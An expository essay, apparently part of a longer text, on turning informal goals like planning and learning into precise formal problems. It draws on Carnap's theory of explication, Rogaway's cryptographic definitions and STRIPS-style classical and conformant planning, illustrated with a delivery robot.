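# Turning informal goals such as planning and learning into precise mathematical problems

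## What it means to explicate a goal

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers often start with a goal stated in ordinary words, such as building a machine that plans or explaining how a child learns, and replace it with an exact problem about which they can prove theorems and run tests. Philosophers use the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. People can explicate goals too, and much of the theory of planning and learning depends on the choices they made in doing so.

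Suppose a firm buys a delivery robot and asks that it plan its round and learn from its mistakes. The request is easy to understand but not yet precise enough to prove anything about. If an engineer claims that her program always plans the round well, "well" could mean that the robot takes the shortest route or that it delivers every parcel before noon. The claim also leaves open whether the robot must settle the whole route in the morning or may decide at each corner, and whether "always" includes days when a bridge closes. "Learn" is ambiguous too. A robot that avoids a blocked street today but drives into it again next week has learned something on one reading and nothing on another. Two engineers who read the words differently could agree on everything the robot did for a month and still disagree about whether it did what the firm asked.

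### Carnap's account of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out rules for explication in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He wanted to make precise what scientists mean when they say that an experiment confirms a theory. He called the vague starting concept the explicandum and the exact concept proposed to replace it the explicatum.

Carnap observed that someone who asks for an explication expects an exact answer to an inexact question. The question "What is the product of 3 and 5?" is already exact, so it needs no explication. He concluded that it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival.

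People should still make the explicandum at least practically clear before proposing a definition. By Carnap's test, a listener understands a speaker's term well enough when the listener can predict how the speaker would apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. For example, an engineer who cannot predict which rounds the firm would call badly planned is not ready to write a definition.

An adequate explicatum must then meet four criteria to a sufficient degree:

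- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have so far used the explicandum, though considerable differences are permissible.
- Exactness: explicit rules, for instance a definition, fix the use of the explicatum and connect it to a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps people to state many general truths, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
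- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other criteria permit.

Simplicity is the least important criterion. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, treats it as a tie-breaker between candidates that do equally well on the other criteria. An explication can be exact without formal language. Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that one of Carnap's standard examples uses none.

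That example is the word "fish", which in older usage meant, roughly, an animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales and seals, defined as a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life. Carnap called the old concept Fish and the new one Piscis. He denied that zoologists had refuted an old belief that whales are fish, because people had applied the word to whales correctly, given what they meant by it. Zoologists changed a rule of language, and they did so because of facts they had discovered.

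Zoologists could instead have chosen Piscis*, a concept Carnap imagined to be as exact as Piscis and closer to ordinary usage because it keeps the whales and seals. They had no use for it because animals that merely live in water have little else in common, while the animals under Piscis share many further properties, so zoologists can state more general truths about them. Österblom doubts that Piscis* could be as exact, because some animals spend only part of their lives in the sea, and he notes that the definition of Piscis is itself out of date, since biologists now exclude mammals mainly on grounds of descent. The example still shows that fruitfulness sometimes matters more than similarity to ordinary usage. Fish remains a good concept for a fishmonger, as Brun remarks, and whether it needs replacing depends on what one wants to do with it.

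### Exactness by degrees

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that exactness is comparative, although Carnap sometimes wrote as if a concept were either exact or not. They argue that people can therefore explicate a concept in steps, with the explicatum of each step becoming the explicandum of the next. Their example is the deductive argument. Aristotle turned the debates of Plato's Academy into a regulated game of questions and answers. He then drew a definition of a valid deduction from the game, and a formal system of premises and conclusions from the definition.

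In Carnap's series, Warm sorts things into kinds, Warmer ranks them, and Temperature assigns them numbers. Along the way, we come to trust the new concept over the old one. Suppose I enter the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer gives the same reading both times, and I trust the thermometer.

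Designers refine goals through the same stages. The firm may start by calling delivery rounds good or bad, then rank them, and finally measure them by a number such as cost. But a ranking can leave some pairs uncompared. Carnap observed that we may be able to compare the work of two scientists in one field and have no idea how to compare a physicist with a historian. A short round with two late parcels and a long round with none may be similarly hard to compare. A designer who assigns each round a cost in euros has decided how they compare, and the firm may not know that this was a decision.

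One explicandum can also have several good explicata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, illustrates this with his work on confirmation. If P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before evidence E arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability given that evidence, then E confirms H absolutely when P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, and incrementally when P(H | E) exceeds P(H). With a threshold of 0.9, evidence that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.4 confirms the hypothesis incrementally but not absolutely, and evidence that lowers it from 0.98 to 0.95 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. His argument failed once Carnap separated the two concepts, because some of the assumptions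 concern absolute confirmation and others concern incremental confirmation.

"The robot has learned" has the same double meaning. It can mean that the robot now makes few mistakes, or that it makes fewer than before.

### Concepts and goals

The International Astronomical Union explicated a concept in 2006 when it defined "planet". Under its definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the purpose was to settle which of several newly discovered bodies should be called planets. "What is learning?" is the same kind of question, and an answer has to let us decide whether a thermostat learns, for example, or whether a muscle learns when it grows with exercise.

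When people explicate a goal, the precise version should match what someone wants first, and ordinary uses of the word second. Asking what a learner must achieve is therefore different from asking what counts as learning. A robot that leaves the factory with a perfect map and never takes a wrong turn has learned nothing, yet it is what the firm wants. The firm would reject a robot that goes from ten mistakes a day to nine, even though that robot has certainly learned.

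The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine came close to this attitude even for concepts. He held that when an expression is troublesome, the task is to find a less troublesome way to serve its purposes. His example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the ordered pair. Mathematicians need only one property of the pair (x, y): if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} has this property, so it can serve as the pair, even though surely nobody meant that set when speaking of pairs.

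The English philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many traditional problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so we lose nothing when they disappear. This may be a fair answer to someone who asks what causality is, but it does not help someone with a practical goal. A firm whose parcels arrive late still needs them to arrive on time after someone has defined that goal more exactly, and a designer who solves a different problem has failed the firm. Strawson's objection therefore has more force against the explication of goals than against the explication of concepts, which was his target.

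### Describing behaviour and setting a standard for it

An exact account of planning can describe how people plan or set a standard for how they ought to. The logician Alfred Tarski made a similar distinction for the word "true", between an account of how people use it and a proposal for how to use it, and he admitted that his own definition had elements of both. Carnap had already faced the issue in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), where he built up our knowledge of the world from elementary experiences. His construction was a rational reconstruction, which, he wrote, "allows and even requires deviations" from the actual process of cognition.

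Observed behavior can be evidence against a description, but not against a standard. Suppose a psychologist proposes that couriers choose the shortest route. If she watches them and they take longer routes, that is evidence against her proposal. If an engineer adopts the shortest route as a standard for his robot, the same observation shows only that the couriers fall short of it. The psychologist and the engineer can write down the same formula, but neither should defend a failed description by calling it an ideal, or recommend a standard on the grounds that people happen to behave that way.

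### The parts of a formal problem

The explicatum of a goal is a formal problem, and it has three parts: the permitted inputs, the permitted solutions, and a success criterion, which determines when a solution counts as good, or how good it is. For the robot's round, one could choose these:

- Input: a depot, numbered 0, addresses numbered 1 to n, and a distance d(i, j) between every two of these places.
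- Solution: an order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ in which the robot visits each address exactly once before it returns to the depot.
- Success criterion: the total distance d(0, v₁) + d(v₁, v₂) + … + d(vₙ, 0) is as small as possible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the travelling salesman problem dates from the nineteenth century, and variants of it now arise in microchip manufacture and X-ray crystallography as well as in logistics. These uses make it fruitful in a looser sense than Carnap's.

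The three parts depend on a formal model, a simplified description of the world. In this model, distances stay the same all day, the robot never breaks down, and no customer minds when the parcel comes. If a bridge may close without warning, a fixed order of addresses is no longer enough, and the robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

"Learn from mistakes" can be made precise in the same way. The input could be a log of past trips, and the possible solutions could be rules for predicting which streets are blocked. The success criterion could be that no more than 5% of next month's predictions are wrong, or that the robot makes no more than twenty wrong predictions in its working life. These criteria define different problems, and a method that solves one may fail at the other.

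Once a problem is exact, one can ask how much computation it takes. Theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains, measure this as a function of the size of the input. They mostly work with decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. Formally, in the treatment of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a decision problem is a set, and the task is to decide whether a given item belongs to it. "Is there a round of at most 40 kilometres?" is the decision version of the robot's problem. Four terms come up constantly:

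- In worst-case analysis, one judges a method by its result on the hardest permitted input, so that a route-finder which is quick for every town of a given size except one counts as slow for that size.
- A method runs in polynomial time when its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, up to a constant factor; theorists commonly take this as the exact counterpart of "feasible", a choice that is open to dispute.
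- NP is the class of decision problems for which one can check a proposed solution behind a "yes" in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find one.
- PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a method can solve with an amount of memory that is polynomial in the input size, however long it takes.

*Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares NP problems to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long time to assemble but can be checked at a glance. Similarly, it is easy to add up the length of a proposed round, but searching through all possible rounds is impractical, since 20 addresses allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ of them even if a round and its reverse count as the same. PSPACE contains every problem in NP because a machine can try candidates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

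### The steps of the work

Dutilh Novaes and Reck divide explication into clarifying the explicandum, constructing the explicatum, and applying the explicatum where the explicandum was previously used. For a formal problem, applying the explicatum involves several separate tests. The order below is for convenience because, as Brun says of explication in general, one may have to return to earlier steps after later ones.

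1. Clarify the aim, with examples of what would and would not satisfy the person who has it.
2. Define the inputs, the solutions and the success criterion.
3. Choose a formal model, and with it what to leave out of the world.
4. Test by proof whether any method can solve the problem, and at what cost.
5. Test by example whether the definition fits the cases that people are sure about.
6. Compare the model with the behaviour of people and machines that plan or learn.
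7. Check the solution against the original aim.

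## From an informal aim to a written definition

### Noticing that something needs a definition

Two people who share a secret key often want to send each other messages that outsiders can neither read nor forge. Cryptographers call this goal authenticated encryption, and they pursued it for decades without defining it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the first definitions to 2000 and argues that they came so late mainly because nobody noticed they were missing. Cryptographers had one definition for keeping a message private and another for the tag that proves who sent it, so they assumed that anyone who wanted both could simply do both. But some ways of combining the two mechanisms fail, and without a definition of the joint goal, nobody could say what it meant for a combination to work.

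The engineer with the delivery robot could make the same mistake with planning and learning. Suppose one part of her program predicts which streets are blocked, and its predictions are accurate for the streets the robot drives. Another part always finds the shortest round on the resulting map. Each part meets its own definition. But once the robot marks a street as blocked, it never drives there again, so it never detects that the street has reopened. The engineer can call this a failure only if she has defined what the two parts should achieve together.

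In 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed Dual Counter Mode, an authenticated-encryption scheme, as an American standard. Barreto (2001), in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours*, wrote that the agency had spent 18 months on it. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and so did several others. Emails that Wagner, Barreto and Shea (2001) circulated include Rogaway's analysis and the agency's withdrawal of the scheme a week later.

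The scheme cut a message into blocks and disguised each block with a mask, which depended on the key and on a nonce, a number the sender uses only once. Rogaway saw that the nonces 0 and 1 lead to closely related masks. For half of all keys, if the sender encrypts the block 0 with nonce 0 and then the block 2 with nonce 1, the two results begin with blocks that differ in one predictable bit. An eavesdropper can therefore tell that the sender sent 0 and then 2 instead of 0 twice. This leak meant that the scheme failed the usual definition of privacy, which requires that an attacker cannot tell apart the encryptions of any two messages of equal length, including messages the attacker chose.

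Rogaway credits the definition. In Rogaway (2012), *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, he says that he is not skilled at attacking things, but that he understood what authenticated encryption was supposed to do and the NSA's designers must not have. I doubt that the episode is strong evidence for this. Rogaway had helped to design a competing scheme, and so had two of the others who broke the NSA's. He also notes in his analysis that Dual Counter Mode was identical to an earlier scheme apart from two changes. The people who broke it knew both the designs and the definition, and either kind of knowledge could explain how quickly they did so.

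A method can also become so familiar that nobody defines its purpose. In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) describes garbled circuits, which let two parties compute a result from their private data without revealing it to each other. Researchers used them for about 25 years, in more than a thousand papers, without defining what a garbled circuit should achieve on its own. When Rogaway and his colleagues wrote a definition, they found that some published claims were false, because the usual construction does not protect against attackers who choose their victims while the protocol is running.

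Rogaway recommends looking for undefined goals among practitioners. When he worked at IBM, the security architects cared a great deal about a system called Kerberos, but none could explain to him what problem it solved. He assumed that they were not wasting their time, and the problem turned out to be important. Researchers can also err by defining a goal that nobody needs. Rogaway worked on protocols that let Alice know Bob was present a moment ago, and came to think this goal nearly pointless, because Bob may have left and Alice has gained nothing that helps her continue the conversation. He allows that it may be exactly what one wants from a smartcard.

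### Separating the senses of a word

Before defining a word, one has to find out whether it names one thing or several. Carnap distinguished two meanings of "probability", the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the relative frequency with which something happens in the long run. A dispatcher who has heard a storm warning may say that the bridge will probably be closed this afternoon, and also that it is closed on 3% of afternoons. The warning changes the first probability but not the second. Carnap thought that many supposedly rival theories of probability were answers to different questions, and so conflicted less than their proponents believed.

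"Learn" has at least four senses that matter to a designer. Suppose a bridge on the robot's route lifts for ships at every high tide.

- Find the rule: the robot works out that the bridge lifts at high tide. A robot that only stores a hundred past lifting times has not done this.
- Predict well: the robot is nearly always right about whether the bridge will be up. It may combine dozens of clues to do so and never arrive at a rule that anyone could state.
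- Act well: the robot delivers on time. It can be wrong about every street that it has no reason to use. A robot that is right about 99% of streets but wrong about the bridge predicts well and delivers late.
- Produce new examples: the robot generates realistic days of traffic that never happened, so that the firm can try out next year's rounds on them. A robot that replays old days has not learned in this sense.

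People use "plan" to mean a list of actions, a policy, or a commitment. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the third sense in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, someone who intends to do something does not keep reconsidering whether to do it. They rule out options that conflict with the intention and have to work out how to carry it out. People need such plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

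Two robots might drive the same streets all morning and still differ in whether they are committed to their plans. Suppose each has promised to deliver a parcel at three o'clock, and at eleven a shortcut opens that would save two kilometres but delay the parcel by an hour. A robot that picks the shortest route at every corner takes the shortcut. A committed robot keeps its promise unless something more serious happens, and the customer who stays at home at three is relying on that. A policy can imitate commitment if the designer includes past promises in the situation the robot responds to. She has to decide whether to include them, and she may overlook that decision if she starts from the definition "a plan is a policy".

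Once the senses of a term have been separated, one can write down the conditions that any definition must meet, before proposing one. Tarski worked this way. *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, a 2014 post on the blog M-Phi, explains that he set conditions of formal correctness, which concern the exactness of the theory itself, and conditions of material adequacy, which tie the theory to the notion people started with. An adequate definition of truth, for example, has to imply every sentence of the pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". For logical consequence, one condition was that true premises must never lead to a false conclusion.

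Tarski's theories passed the tests that Tarski had set. The post defends him on the grounds that his conditions captured the core of each notion, which is a fair defence as long as other people would accept the conditions without having seen the theory. A designer can check this by asking the firm first. For "learn" she might propose these conditions:

1. The robot does better on days that are not in its log, which excludes a robot that merely memorises.
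2. The improvement comes from the log, so that a log from another town would not produce it.
3. The improvement comes within as many trips as the firm can afford.

The firm may well strike out the second condition, since a perfect map from the factory would suit it just as well.

A list of known failures is a poor substitute for a definition. Before 1993, some cryptographers checked their protocols against a catalogue of attacks. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, objected that it is easy to construct an insecure protocol that withstands every attack in the catalogue. Similarly, an engineer who ensures that the robot never repeats last year's mistakes has not yet defined a good round.

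### What a thing is and how good it is

Rogaway advises people to define an object's syntax, meaning what kind of object it is, separately from how good it is. He illustrates this with the pseudorandom generator, which Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao defined in the early 1980s. Programs often need more random bits than a computer can easily collect, so it would be useful to stretch a few truly random bits into many bits that look random.

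Rogaway asks what it means to generate random-looking bits and warns against thinking in terms of anticipated solutions. Blum, Micali and Yao treated randomness as a property of the process that produces the strings, rather than a feature of the strings themselves, such as having about as many ones as zeros. No single string can pass their test, however irregular it looks, because someone can write a program that contains the string and recognises it.

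Syntactically, a pseudorandom generator is any function G: {0, 1}ⁿ → {0, 1}ᴺ, with N > n ≥ 1, that takes an n-bit seed s and returns N bits. This definition does not require the output to look random, so the function G(s) = 0²⁰⁰, which turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros, is a pseudorandom generator.

The measure of quality involves a second program, the distinguisher D. It has a button that it can press as often as it likes, and each press gives it a string of N bits. It plays one of two games without knowing which:

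- In game 1, each press picks a fresh random seed s and returns G(s).
- In game 0, each press returns N truly random bits.

D ends by outputting 1 if it judges that it is in game 1, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage against G is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

D can tell the games apart almost perfectly if its advantage is close to 1, and does hardly better than guessing if it is close to 0. Against the generator of zeros, D can press the button once and output 1 if it gets 200 zeros. This always happens in game 1 and happens with probability 2^(−200) in game 0, so the advantage is 1 − 2^(−200) and the generator is almost as bad as possible.

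A generator that outputs its seed twice fails less obviously. Its strings can look irregular, but D can detect them just by comparing the two halves. The halves of a random 200-bit string match with probability 2^(−100), so D has an advantage of 1 − 2^(−100).

The first function is a bad generator, but it is still a generator. We have to define what a generator is before we can say what it should do, and if the definition included only good generators, we could not use it to compare bad ones. Similarly, a delivery route that crosses the town twelve times is still a route, and we can measure how bad it is by its length.

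The choice of syntax also limits which standards one can set later. A fixed order of addresses cannot include a response to a closed bridge, so no success criterion can reward a good one. Cryptographers met this problem with encryption, where the older syntax took a key and a message. Rogaway now prefers a syntax that adds a header, for data such as the sender's network address, and a value that changes with every message. Without the header, he argues, network designers who want to authenticate an address have to improvise their own cryptography, usually without realising it.

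Rogaway also finds it useful to separate the model, which fixes what can happen, from the goal, which fixes what counts as success. A blockcipher scrambles strings of one fixed length under a secret key, and someone with the key can unscramble them. In the usual model, an attacker can have any strings scrambled and can choose each one after seeing the earlier results. Several goals are possible within this model. One is that the attacker cannot recover the key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and returns every string unchanged meets this goal, since its output contains no information about the key. Most theorists adopted a definition that requires the attacker to be unable to tell the cipher from a random permutation, which is a random one-to-one matching of the strings with each other. Few real attackers have as much freedom as this model gives them, but allowing that much can be sensible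 when defining a basic component.

Separating the goal from the model also helps with the robot. The goal is that every parcel arrives by noon. The model specifies whether one bridge or all of them may close, and whether the robot learns of a closure by radio or only when it reaches the bridge. Two engineers who disagree about whether the robot plans well may agree on the goal and differ only in their assumptions about the bridges.

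### Asymptotic and concrete definitions

No pseudorandom generator is safe from every distinguisher. A distinguisher can take one string, try every seed, and output 1 if any seed produces that string. With n-bit seeds and N-bit outputs, its advantage is at least 1 − 2^(n−N), which is almost 1 when n = 100 and N = 200. But trying all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds at a billion per second would take about forty trillion years. A useful definition therefore has to exclude distinguishers that take too long and allow very small advantages. Cryptographers have done this in two ways.

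In the asymptotic approach, the generator accepts seeds of every length n, and it is secure if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has only a negligible advantage. A quantity ε(n) is negligible if, for every c > 0, it is smaller than n^(−c) for all sufficiently large n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but n^(−10) is not. This definition gives a clear answer about whether a generator is secure as n grows, but not about whether 100-bit seeds are long enough.

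The concrete approach, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway popularised, keeps n fixed and never defines "secure". A theorem bounds the advantage an attacker can get with a given amount of time and number of questions, and the user decides whether that bound is acceptable.

In one respect the two approaches differ only slightly. Both are based on the game with the button, and an experienced reader can usually translate a proof from one into the other. Rogaway calls good definitions robust in this sense, because people can work out the details differently without losing the core idea.

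Rogaway nevertheless thinks that the choice between asymptotic and concrete definitions changed what cryptographers worked on. The early researchers came from complexity theory and kept its habits. An asymptotic definition treats all polynomials alike, so they had little reason to care whether a method took n² steps or n⁸. They studied which kinds of cryptographic object can be built from which others, and they neglected blockciphers, which usually have no n to increase. Theorists and practitioners went to different conferences and ignored each other's work. As concrete definitions spread, researchers began to publish tighter bounds for existing methods and to design new methods with better bounds. Rogaway himself campaigned for concrete definitions, and he concedes that most fields have a gap between theory and practice, which the asymptotic approach widened but did not create.

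His example of hash functions is easier to check. A hash function condenses a string of any length into a digest of, say, 160 bits. Users want it to be hard to find a collision, which is a pair of different strings with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because there are twice as many 161-bit strings as digests. So for any hash function, there is a very short program that contains a colliding pair and prints it, even if nobody knows what that pair is. A definition that requires that no efficient program can find a collision therefore rules out every hash function.

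In 1987 the cryptographer Ivan Damgård concluded that theorists must consider whole families of hash functions, from which the user picks one by a published key. Rogaway read this as a student and found it undeniable, although common hash functions had no key. In 2006 he pointed out that theorists can keep a single function if they change their theorems to give an explicit recipe for turning any successful attack on a protocol into a collision. Families had seemed necessary because of the habit of defining security asymptotically, which nobody had thought to question.

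A designer of learning machines faces the same choice. If a guarantee says only that the number of trips the robot needs is polynomial in n, the number of streets, the robot could still need n³ trips, which is a billion in a town with a thousand streets. The firm would rather know whether 500 trips are enough.

### Errors and repairs

In Rogaway's experience, first versions of complicated definitions usually contain poor choices or outright bugs, and his work with Bellare provides an example. Before two computers communicate privately, they agree on a session key, a fresh secret that they use only for that conversation. Bellare and Rogaway complained in 1993 that the problem of agreeing on this key lacked "even a meaningful definition", despite hundreds of papers about it. Many of the proposed protocols had turned out to be flawed.

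Their model gives the attacker control of the whole network. She can read, change, delay and replay every message, and start as many sessions as she likes. If she passes on all messages faithfully, she does no more harm than a wire, so a party could still be sure of its partner even though every message comes from her. They therefore called an authentication protocol secure if faithful relaying is the only way she can get a party to accept.

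For the session key they used another pair of games. The attacker can ask for the keys of other sessions, because real keys sometimes leak. At some point she makes a test query on a session, receives either its real key or a random one, and has to say which. The test doesn't count if she has already asked for that session's key or for the partner session's key, since the two are the same.

Soon after Bellare and Rogaway published a version of this definition in 1995, Charles Rackoff found a protocol that satisfied it but was unsafe for certain applications that later used the key. Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway (2000), in *Authenticated Key Exchange Secure against Dictionary Attacks*, trace the fault to a single restriction, that the test query had to be the attacker's last query.

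A hypothetical protocol shows how such a restriction can hide a flaw. After two computers have agreed on a key, each answers "yes" to anyone who sends it that key and "no" to anyone who sends anything else. Under the 1995 definition, these answers don't help the attacker, because she has no realistic chance of guessing the key before the test and may not ask anything more after it.

Now suppose the dispatcher encrypts an order to the robot, either "go" or "wait", by adding the key to it bit by bit. The attacker intercepts the result and subtracts "go" from it, which gives her the key if the order was "go". She sends this possible key to the robot and learns the order from its answer. Bellare and Rogaway repaired the definition by letting the attacker keep asking questions after the test. She can then send the robot the key she received in the test and find out whether it is real, so the invented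 protocol fails the definition, as it should.

The original definition covered only the protocol itself, although people agree on keys only to use them. The University of Texas lecture slides *Formal Model for Secure Key Exchange* point out that a protocol can be correct on its own but completely broken when used as part of a larger system.

The word "partner" caused more trouble, since the definition has to say which sessions share a key. In 1993, two sessions were partners if their records of the conversation matched. Rogaway came to think that this relied on an irrelevant detail of how the messages look. In 1995, he and Bellare required only that a suitable function exist that assigns partners based on all the messages. He regretted this almost immediately because the idea was hard to explain and matched no strong intuition. In *Examining Indistinguishability-Based Proof Models for Key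 Establishment Protocols*, Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock report that the function in the 1995 paper later proved to be flawed. The 2000 version gives each session an explicit identifier, but Choo and colleagues found a fault there too. In its basic form, the definition in effect forbids the attacker to take over any of the parties, which allows an insecure protocol to be proven secure.

A rival definition from 2001 also needed repair. It didn't cover several classes of attack, so LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin extended it in *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange*. Throughout these repairs, cryptographers kept the central idea that an attacker should be unable to tell the real key from a random one.

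Sometimes the core of a definition is wrong. In 2012 three cryptographers defined a form of authenticated encryption for devices that must encrypt a long message while still reading it. About a dozen entrants in an international competition soon claimed to satisfy the definition. Rogaway argues that it makes little sense, because an attacker who can put her own text in front of a secret can recover the whole secret with a few requests. The definition also makes the size of the pieces into which the message is cut a fixed property of the method, although how much a device can hold in memory depends on the device. Rogaway and his colleagues had to change the syntax to fix this, letting the user decide where to cut the message.

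This case also counts against one of Rogaway's own rules. In 2004 he proposed judging a definition mainly by how widely researchers use it and whether they say interesting things with it. By the first test, the 2012 definition was a great success. Wide use shows that researchers wanted a definition, but only a separate argument showed that this one didn't give them what they wanted.

### The value of definitions when machines solve problems

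If solving a stated problem becomes easy, stating the right problem might become the valuable part of the work. Zhao (2026), in *Explicational statistics*, argues that this is happening in statistics. Using Carnap's terms, Zhao describes a piece of explicational knowledge as a notion from some subject, a mathematical quantity, and the connection between them. For example, the notion of a typical age goes with the mean, because the mean is the number closest to everyone's age if one measures closeness by squared error. The median is the closest by absolute error, so at least two quantities can make "typical" precise. AI systems can run analyses and prove theorems, but someone has to decide which quantity they should estimate.

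Zhao concedes that AI can formulate problems too, and mentions the many efforts to build agents for automated scientific discovery. But Zhao gives three reasons why AI should still struggle with harder cases. People often cannot say what they want to ask until they have explored the problem. New concepts are by definition absent from an AI system's training data. And choosing among countless possible definitions requires judging what is worth pursuing.

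The second reason would also imply that AI systems can't prove new theorems, since those are absent from the training data too, yet Zhao accepts that they do. The other two reasons are better, and they apply to goals at least as much as to concepts, since only the firm can say how many extra kilometres a punctual parcel is worth. But a machine could record the firm's preferences among sample rounds and write a success criterion that fits them. The firm would still have to judge the rounds, but turning its judgements into a formula might not need a person.

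Zhao tests the argument on one project, which used data on gene activity in the brain cells of mice that had spent time near an aggressive mouse. Zhao wanted a quantity that would describe the whole population of cells. After studying three-dimensional pictures of the data, Zhao defined a number that is more negative when two types of cell have similar gene activity but lie far apart along the surface that the data form. Zhao then asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to propose the best quantity on its own. Claude proposed something very different, and Zhao took this as a sign that AI does not replicate the author's judgement.

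This evidence is weak because it rests on a single request to a single system. A different answer may also be just as good, and the paper reports no comparison of the two by biologists. Zhao also reports that Claude did some of the conceptual work. It identified Carnap's concept as the right expression of the paper's ideas and suggested formulas while Zhao was developing the method behind the pictures.

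A better test would give people and AI systems the same vague aims and ask specialists to judge the resulting definitions without knowing who wrote them. As solutions become easier to produce, good definitions become more valuable whoever writes them, but the people who write definitions become more valuable only if AI systems do badly on this test.

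## Planning as a family of formal problems

After defining "plan", one still needs a formal model to plan in. Computer scientists have developed several, which differ mainly in what the planner knows and can observe. *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* (Geffner and Bonet, 2013) starts from a basic model and derives the others by dropping its assumptions. What changes at each step can be seen in a small task where the delivery robot and a parcel are in room A and the firm wants the parcel in room B.

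### Classical planning

In the basic model, the robot knows the initial situation and every action has exactly one result. Researchers call this classical planning. A problem is a tuple (S, s₀, G, A, f, c):

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state at the start.
- G is the set of goal states.
- A(s) is the set of actions available in state s.
- f(a, s) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s.
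- c(a, s) is the cost of doing so, which is positive.

A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G, where each action is available in the state where it is taken. The success criterion can be met by any such plan, or only by one with the lowest total cost.

A full list of states soon becomes too long to write down, so most planning programs describe a state by the facts that are true in it. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, introduced an influential way to do this. STRIPS was a program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. Each action had a precondition, a "delete list" of facts that stop being true and an "add list" of facts that become true. The parcel task needs three actions:

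| Action | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick in A | robot in A, parcel in A | parcel in A | parcel held |
| Move from A to B | robot in A | robot in A | robot in B |
| Drop in B | robot in B, parcel held | parcel held | parcel in B |

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, writes a simplified version of such problems as a tuple (P, O, I, G), where P is the set of relevant facts, O the set of actions, I the set of facts true at the start, and G the facts that the goal requires to be true or false. A state s is then a set of true facts, and an action whose precondition holds turns it into

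s′ = (s \ delete list) ∪ add list.

The initial state is {robot in A, parcel in A}. Picking up the parcel gives {robot in A, parcel held}, moving to room B gives {robot in B, parcel held}, and dropping the parcel gives {robot in B, parcel in B}, which satisfies the goal. No shorter plan exists, because the robot has to grip the parcel, change rooms and let go, and each action does only one of these.

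The lists name only what changes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the paper, explain that an earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate statement for every relation that an action left alone, such as boxes staying where they are when the robot moves. After each move, the system might then have to prove that a box was still in its place. Computer scientists call this difficulty the frame problem. STRIPS avoided it by treating a fact as true until an action deletes it. This convention saves a great deal of work, but it in effect assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

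Fikes and Nilsson tried STRIPS on three tasks, one of which was to turn on a light switch that was too high for the robot. In just under two minutes, the program found a plan with six steps: go to a box, climb onto it, climb off again, push the box to the switch, climb onto it, and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless, but the success criterion required only that the plan reach the goal. The plan solved the formal problem, but the real robot could not carry it out because it could not climb boxes or operate switches.

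### Planning without sensing

Suppose the parcel may be in A or in a third room C, a door connects every pair of rooms, and the robot cannot detect where the parcel is. A set S₀ of possible initial states then replaces the single initial state s₀. If an action can have several outcomes, a set F(a, s) of possible next states also replaces the single next state f(a, s). The tuple is now (S, S₀, G, A, F, c). It contains no probabilities, so each state is either possible or impossible.

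In conformant planning, a solution is still a fixed sequence of actions, but it has to reach the goal from every state in S₀, however the actions turn out. A program can check a plan by tracking the belief state, the set of states that are still possible. Action a changes the belief state b to the union of the sets F(a, s) for all s in b. The plan succeeds if the final belief state contains only goal states.

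If picking does nothing when the parcel is elsewhere or already in the gripper, the robot can pick, move to C, pick, move to B, and drop. After the first pick, the parcel is either in the gripper or in C. After the second, it is in the gripper in both cases, so the robot doesn't need to know where it started. The plan always takes five actions, although three would be enough if the parcel started in A.

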